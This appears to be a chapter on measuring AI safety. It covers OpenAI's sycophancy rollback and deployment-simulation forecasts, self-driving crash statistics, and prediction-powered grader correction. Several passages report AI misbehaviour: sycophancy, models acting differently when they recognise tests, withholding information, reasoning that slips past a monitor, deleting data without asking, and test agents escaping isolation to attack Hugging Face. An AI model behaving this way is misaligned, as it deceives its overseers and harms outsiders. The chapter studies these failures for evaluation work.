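OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a new version of a model. It ran fixed tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, which it treats as a proxy for how useful a model is, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies and how much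 they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured **sycophancy**, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. The company released the new version on the basis of the test results and user data, despite the testers' impressions.

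The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither post estimates how many of them the update harmed.

### User approval as a proxy

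OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since the company had trained the model partly to win approval, a live comparison that measured approval was likely to favour it, whether or not its advice had improved. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because the same kind of rating was used as both a training target and a test.

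Approval is a reasonable proxy when people can judge a reply immediately. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can see whether it works, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who wants to stop taking their medication may be pleased by a reply that calls the decision brave, and any harm will come later. Suppose 5% of conversations are about a decision the user will regret, and agreeing with the user raises the share of thumbs-up in those conversations from 60% to 80%. Endorsing those bad decisions would then raise average approval by one percentage point, and a larger live comparison would only measure that rise more precisely.

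OpenAI first responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better measure than an instant rating but is still a kind of approval. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try updates early. It also committed to blocking launches over deception, personality problems and similar concerns, even when live comparisons look good.

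The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they had disliked an update that turned out to be fine. If they find something slightly off in every version, their warnings are hard to act on. A sycophancy test would probably catch the same fault if it came back, but not a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

### Simulating a release

One way to look for unexpected faults is to see how a new model answers ordinary messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

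1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers freeze a grader's instructions for every known kind of misbehaviour, and the grader then labels each reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
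5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader, itself a version of GPT-5, checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task.

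Williams and colleagues already had the results for the older models when they ran the simulations of those models. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main findings for GPT-5.4 use the April forecasts.

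### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories, so three new releases gave 27 chances to predict whether a category's rate would go up or down.

| Cases | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
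| Rate changed by less | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 (78%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the headline figures of 92% and 54% without mentioning that they come from 13 cases. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts were about extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the tests predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the figures for all cases are closer to what it could expect in practice.

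The simulation also predicts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

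The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as flagged replies per 100,000.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
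| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is the best argument for the method, since it showed in advance that the rate would triple. The forecast for emotional reliance is more worrying, particularly after the GPT-4o update. The simulation predicted a slight fall, but the actual rate was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. The forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search.

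To compare methods formally, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where N is the number of replies in the sample, K is the number that the grader flagged and p is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The simulation beat difficult prompts in six of the nine categories. If neither method were better, the average scores would favour the simulation by this much about 5% of the time (p = 0.0469). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the results. With the forecasts registered before release, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

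The simulation did not predict rates better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). It had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Many rates hardly moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was often nearly right, while the simulation added errors. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. A developer who assumes no change can never predict that a new model will be worse, so the simulation may still be more useful even if its average score is no better.

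This scoring rule gives little weight to rare misbehaviour. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is about 100 times as large when the true rate is 300 in 100,000 as when it is 3 in 100,000, though a developer might care far more about the rarer problem.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A company that relied on the forecasts to approve the model would have expected less misbehaviour than occurred.

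### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users send different messages after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own release. If R(old) is the rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's release, R(new) is the rate on conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, and R(real) is the actual rate, then

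R(old) / R(real) = [R(old) / R(new)] × [R(new) / R(real)]

The first ratio on the right reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects faults in the simulation. They can partly cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the real product, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team had generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch it says it has since fixed. This is an engineering problem, probably easier to solve than predicting what users will ask.

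Tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to other software, and letting an untested model make them on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A language model judge saw a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

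The conversations also change over time. Within a single release, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations. Their method replaces just one reply, so it can't measure how a user and a new model influence each other over a long exchange. Early experiments with several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

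### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations also have the advantage over invented prompts that they don't look like a test. **Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. To measure it in GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for **metagaming**, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task.

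| | Ordinary tests | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.12% |

The top row is less alarming than it looks. The ordinary tests included maths exams and coding exercises, and the classifier relied largely on obvious signs such as an exam-style question. A model that can recognise an exam when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. The metagaming figures are stronger evidence of a problem, because they describe the model's reasoning during the task. The metagaming rate was between 62% and 76% in the two groups of alignment tests.

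A model that behaves better on tasks it identifies as likely tests can appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model breaks a rule on 1% of those tasks and 10% of other tasks. If it identifies 60% of test cases as likely tests, its measured rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. If the next version has the same two rates but identifies 90% of test cases, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The developer would report that rule-breaking had more than halved, although nothing had changed for users.

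Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training reduced the rate at which the model o3 deliberately withheld or distorted information from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautions that better recognition of tests may have contributed to the improvement.

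However, models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Perhaps they treated the warnings in the tests as part of a puzzle. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models, even though the rates they gave were wrong.

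Simulated conversations closely matched real ones when GPT-5.2 answered messages from its own release without complicated tools. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistent responses from a simulated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial, and newer models are better at noticing such inconsistencies.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI now publishes these forecasts with new models, but has had trouble checking them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called them experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July the company had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. OpenAI instead had GPT-5.5 answer messages from that model's own release, and found that the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This checks how realistic the simulation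 is but doesn't account for changes in what users ask.

The best later evidence comes from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation suggested that the model, used as a coding agent, would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When staff began using it, monitoring showed increases of a similar size. OpenAI ran both the simulation and the monitoring, so this isn't an independent check.

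OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. For GPT-5.6, the company's monitor judged coding agents by their written reasoning. If it judged Astra the same way, part of the drop in flags may be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

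Outside researchers can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and they picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. An outside group could therefore make a rough forecast for any company's model, but it would need the company's help to check the forecast's accuracy.

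### What a correct forecast leaves out

Even a perfect forecast would predict only how often a grader flags a model's replies. If the grader wrongly flags the same kinds of harmless replies before and after release, the predicted and observed rates will match, but both will be too high. OpenAI found this kind of error in a separate test of GPT-5.5. The model's score for hate had fallen because the grader flagged translations of hateful text that people had asked for, which the company's rules allow. OpenAI also says its grader for fabricated facts is imprecise.

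The "actual" rates also describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 did not account for the other safeguards around the model, so users would probably see fewer bad replies than predicted.

Like other behaviour rates, these rates don't measure what happens to people. According to the grader, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in about 32 of every 100,000 replies, but this doesn't show whether anyone became dependent on the model or withdrew from their friends. One person could have received many of those replies, and a reply that the grader passed could have badly hurt someone else.

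OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had sent just one message a week, a failure at that rate would have happened 2,500 times a week.

The rate of common misbehaviour is unlikely to indicate the risk that a model will help with a major attack, because even two common faults can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of hateful replies more than doubled, while the rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell by about a third.

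Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the results to match their true share of traffic. This could reduce the testing needed to find rare failures, provided that old conversations can provoke them. A new model may fail at tasks that users could not have given its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access to the model.

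## Crash records, incident reports and the difficulty of counting rare harm

Self-driving cars probably have the fullest record of real harm of any AI system. A crash usually leaves visible damage, and companies that run these cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. Even so, it has been hard to tell whether the cars crash less often than human drivers, and fatal crashes are still too rare for a precise comparison.

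### When a human takes over

California has collected crash reports for autonomous vehicles since 2014 and, until recently, also collected data on a proxy, the **disengagement**. A disengagement is a switch out of autonomous mode, usually because a human test driver takes over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* limited the term to cases where the technology failed or safety required the switch. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* describes the reports for the year to November 2025.

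A company's rate of disengagements per mile depends on where its cars drive, so ranking companies by this rate can be misleading. Suppose a company's test drivers take over ten times per 10,000 miles downtown and once per 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If the company reduces its downtown driving from 80% to 20% of its miles, its overall rate falls from 8.2 to 2.8 per 10,000 miles without any change to the software.

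The rate also depends on what the company tells its drivers. Drivers told to take over whenever they feel uneasy will record more disengagements than drivers told to wait, and will probably have fewer crashes. Rewarding drivers for a low count would therefore encourage them to take risks. Finally, the company has to decide which takeovers to report. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, describes the old reporting requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. That is broader than the regulation's wording, so two companies could reasonably have counted different things.

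California dropped its requirement for disengagement reports in April 2026 because, according to the DMV, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if it follows a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the other data that companies must supply, including collisions, hard braking, miles travelled and immobilisations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person's help. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the exact duties depend on the permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver.

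Most of these measures are still proxies, since a hard stop might be a mistake or might have saved a cyclist. The mileage is probably the most useful addition, because it turns a collision count into a rate.

### Crashes per million miles

Differences in reporting can distort comparisons between the crash rates of self-driving and conventional cars. In an early comparison, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* used reports from September 2014 to March 2017 and found one crash per 42,017 miles for self-driving cars, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. The reported rate was therefore about 12 times as high for self-driving cars. But companies had to report their self-driving cars' crashes regardless of the amount of damage, and 60% of those crashes were low-impact, at relative speeds below 10 mph. People often don't report crashes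 that minor.

Later researchers tried to count the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Its human crash rate comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

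Waymo publishes a running comparison that uses much the same methods and covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The last two columns below are calculated from Waymo's percentages and numbers of avoided crashes.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 | 1,024 |
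| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58 |

The bottom row shows the largest percentage reduction but is based on only three crashes. With so few, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the human figure were exactly right, the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, though even 85% would be a large improvement.

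*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Its researchers started with the crash reports that all companies filed from 2021 to 2024, then removed duplicates and cases that weren't really crashes on public roads. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

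The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, which would have had about 200 at the human rate. If they left out too many crashes and the right count was 128, the reduction would be 36%, and Waymo's cars would still have crashed less often.

### Which humans, on which roads

Most objections to these results are about the human baseline. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally that people don't report to the police, but the share may differ in the cities where Waymo operates. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

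The choice of city for the baseline matters more. Waymo's baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Its cars had 0.67 per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the local baseline but only 66% below the one for Phoenix. The company also adjusts each city's baseline to give more weight to the streets its cars use most. This makes sense, since a taxi spends more time downtown than the average car does, but the result then depends partly on a statistical model of where crashes happen. IIHS found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, but its study covers an earlier period and counts police-reportable crashes instead of injuries, so this doesn't contradict Waymo's figure.

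The average human driver may also be too low a standard. IIHS's president points out that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. If a robotaxi replaces a trip with a sober professional, the professional's crash rate is the better comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its baseline. Waymo's crash rate was lower than theirs, but the rate for Cruise, another robotaxi company, was much higher. Waymo's record therefore doesn't show that self-driving cars in general are safer.

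Waymo's comparison also cannot be extended to all roads. Its baseline leaves out freeways, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars travel only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

Even without mileage data, researchers can compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of all crashes falls too. But a type's share can also rise while its count falls, so a high share doesn't show that a company's cars are unusually prone to that type of crash. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected with human drivers. These crashes still made up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected with human drivers, because other types fell even more.

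### The rule of three

Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because there are so few of them. Suppose that a harm has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible p after a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

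For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives no dangerous replies in 1,000 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, according to the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, considered how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Their report for RAND, a research institute, uses US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance required is

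3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling at 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years.

Even much safer cars would probably fail this test. If self-driving cars had half the death rate of human drivers, they would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and after two, to about 578 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes, and criticises earlier calculations for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such small counts. Passing the test would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. According to the same paper, RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles.

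Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's figure, but it would count as this kind of evidence only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars. The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. A company that keeps updating its software is in effect adding up miles from many drivers, and an update last week could have introduced a fault that could not have shown up in the earlier miles.

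### Harms that must not happen once

For some harms, such as an AI system helping someone start an epidemic, one event would be too many. A clean record is very weak evidence that one won't happen. Suppose an operator expects a billion conversations next year and wants to be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe that year is below 1%. The chance per conversation would have to be below about one in 100 billion. By the rule of three, the operator would need 300 billion past conversations without a catastrophe to have that confidence.

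The operator would also have to expose people to the risk while collecting that evidence. And the calculation assumes that future conversations resemble past ones, but a determined group planning an attack is not a random sample of past users. For harms like this, developers have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as whether the model can perform the steps an attack requires and whether the safeguards still work when experts try to break them.

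### Minor harm as a proxy for major harm

Another option is to count less serious events, which happen more often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with test drivers were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events, which the company used to track longer-term improvement. This treats minor events as a proxy for serious ones, which works only if both have the same causes.

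Suppose a software update cut Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes by a quarter but doubled its 15 injury crashes at intersections. Its total number of injury crashes would fall from 183 to 176, so the update would look like a slight improvement. But intersection crashes tend to be more violent, so the update could easily cause more deaths. In the human baseline, there are about 60 crashes with an airbag deployment for every 100 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 34 for every 100 front-to-rear injury crashes.

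The oil company BP made a mistake of this kind at its US refineries. On 23 March 2005, an accident at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine how it managed safety at all five US refineries.

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, excessive pressure, corrosion and failed equipment, which can cause fires and explosions. BP had emphasised personal safety, and its injury rates had improved considerably. The company took this as a sign that its process safety was also acceptable, which the panel said gave it false confidence. The US Department of Energy (2007) repeated the warning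 in an advisory.

Injury rates are outcome measures, and a fall in them is a real improvement. But better footwear and safer driving don't stop a tank from overfilling. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion. A safety campaign then halves the injuries, while postponed maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion. There is a 98% chance that the next year's record will show 20 injuries and no explosion, which would make the plant look much safer.

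The panel did not try to establish what caused the Texas City accident, so its report doesn't prove that relying on injury rates led to those deaths. But the panel did find problems that an injury rate would not reveal. BP's system did not ensure that its refineries promptly met company standards for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices, and investigating near misses. Compliance with these standards is also a proxy, but it measures work that helps prevent an ordinary fault from leading to an explosion. The panel also warned that a period without a process accident does not necessarily mean all is well and can breed complacency. If an accident is expected once in a century, even a badly run plant is likely to go ten years without one.

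An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in user complaints as evidence that its model had become less likely to help with a serious crime. Complaints mostly concern rude, wrong or unhelpful replies, and someone who got useful help with a crime would have no reason to complain.

### Incident reports without a denominator

Most AI systems have no record comparable to crashes per mile. The public instead has reports of individual incidents. Some appear in court documents or company statements, and public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports.

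Without a denominator, an incident count can't show how risky a system is. The federal crash database has this problem even for cars, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and ten involving Zoox's. Zoox may have had fewer because its cars were safer or because they drove much less. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Counts also tend to grow with use. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of California's early reports, found a correlation of 0.73 between the miles driven in a month and the number of accidents.

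Crashes can be counted per mile driven, but chatbots have no clear equivalent of a mile. If ten of a million users died by suicide, but only 5,000 users had ever discussed suicide with the chatbot, the number of people in distress may be a better denominator than the total number of users. Neither rate would show how many of the deaths would have happened without the chatbot.

Crash reporting is also uneven. Self-driving car companies report far more of their minor crashes than human drivers do, partly because they risk penalties if they don't. In 2025, a change to the federal rules raised the damage threshold for reporting their crashes, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers, so the number of reports could fall without any change in how the cars drive. An operator that examines its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may therefore appear less safe.

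People can disagree about what caused an incident. In the early California reports, the self-driving car was at fault in one of twelve accidents, but in most of the others the human driver seems to have expected the car to behave differently. An engineer might therefore want to change how the car drives even when a lawyer could reasonably blame the human.

### Test agents that reached real systems

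In 2026, AI agents at two developers reached external systems during tests or training. The dates of these incidents show how long an incident can stay out of any public count.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Attack disclosed 16 July; detailed reports 26 August |
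| Anthropic models breached three organisations | During tests going back to April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

The dates for the first case come from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. Four days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The second case comes from Anadolu Agency's report of 31 July, and the third from the Press Trust of India's report on OpenAI's account. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

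Anyone who counted such incidents at the end of June would have missed Anthropic's, although some of the tests involved had taken place two months earlier. A low count for recent months may therefore only mean that nobody has found or announced the incidents yet. This delay also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is safer than its predecessor, because people have had less time to discover what the new one has done.

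The number of agents involved doesn't provide a useful rate either. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (58%) took part. But the agents had been exchanging messages, so their actions were not independent, and the attack was closer to one failure than to 700. For the same reason, a test in which 1,200 connected agents cause no incidents should not count as 1,200 trials in the rule of three.

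The cause is also open to interpretation. Anthropic said its tests had been misconfigured, which suggests the fault lay with the people who set them up. But when a model breaks into a real organisation during a misconfigured test, that is also evidence about the model's behaviour. If the developer records the incident only as a configuration error, it may fix the test without changing the model. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. If that is right, stronger isolation would protect outsiders but wouldn't remove the incentive to seek that information.

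### What a single incident can establish

Because of these faults, incident reports are a poor way to compare systems, but they are much better at revealing kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Only two of the 210 safety benchmarks described earlier look for such failures. A test that gives one agent one task can't reveal hundreds of agents coordinating an attack, even if evaluators repeat it many times.

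One well-documented incident is also enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. METR found that agents that were supposed to be isolated during tests had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which shows that the isolation failed even without a denominator to calculate a rate. Before July, a developer might have cited that isolation to argue that its agents couldn't affect outsiders.

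Developers can then build the missing test by running many groups of agents in a properly sealed copy of the same setting and recording how often any group tries to leave it. Each group would count as one trial, so 300 groups without an attempt would put the upper limit on the rate of attempts at about 1%. Developers could also search old logs for earlier attempts that failed or went unnoticed, since near misses provide the same warning without anyone being harmed.

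## Using proxies and outcomes together

Searching old logs for near misses can mean reading millions of conversations, so developers leave most of the reading to an automatic grader. The grader's mistakes can badly distort a count of rare events, but people can correct the count by checking a random sample.

### Correcting a grader with a small checked sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to make this correction for predictions from any machine-learning system. For a grader, the estimate is

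estimated rate = grader's rate on unchecked cases + (people's rate − grader's rate on checked cases)

Suppose a grader flags 2.0% of 10,000 conversations as harmful. People then check another 500, chosen at random, and flag 15 of them (3.0%), while the grader flags 11 of the same 500 (2.2%). The grader's rate was 0.8 percentage points too low in the checked sample, so the estimate for all conversations is 2.0% + 0.8% = 2.8%.

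If each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the variance of this estimate is

variance of (grader's label − person's label) / 500 + variance of grader's labels / 10,000

Suppose that people and the grader both flagged nine of the conversations, people flagged six that the grader passed, and the grader flagged two that people passed. The variance of the combined estimate is about 0.0159/500 + 0.0196/10,000 = 0.000034, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 3.9%. The 500 checked conversations alone would give an estimate of 3.0%, with an interval from 1.5% to 4.5%. Using the grader adds about as much precision as checking another 360 conversations by hand.

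The interval is still wide because the correction depends on only eight disagreements. If people had found one more harmful conversation that the grader missed, the estimate would have risen by 0.2 points. Running the grader on a million conversations instead of 10,000 would shrink the margin of error only from 1.14 points to 1.11. To reduce it to half a point, people would have to check about 3,500 conversations. If two versions of a model were compared using 500 checks each, the margin of error for the difference would be about 1.6 points, so a fall from 2.8% to 2.0% could easily be due to chance.

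A bad grader can make the estimate less precise. If people and the grader had flagged entirely different conversations, they would have disagreed on 26, and the margin would have been 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 for the checked sample alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of the method, PPI++, that adjusts the weight given to the grader's predictions. In the example, the estimate is 2.8% with full weight on the grader and 3.0% with none.

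People must also check some conversations that the grader didn't flag, or they will never see the problems it missed. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't affect which cases people check next. If a team finds several bad replies about medication and then checks more conversations on that topic, it needs one of the newer versions that allow for this.

Ji, Lei and Zrnic (*Predictions as Surrogates*, 2026) show that this method is closely related to older work on surrogate outcomes. They also suggest recalibrating the predictions first, using the checked cases to learn which outcome usually goes with each prediction for each kind of case. For example, a grader might be given only the text of a conversation, while the people checking it also know the user's age. If the grader misses harmful replies more often when the user is a teenager, the developer can adjust the grader's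 labels for that group.

### When the grader treats two models differently

Checking is expensive, so developers may want to reuse one checked sample for several models. From that sample, they can estimate the grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless replies it passes), then calculate

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

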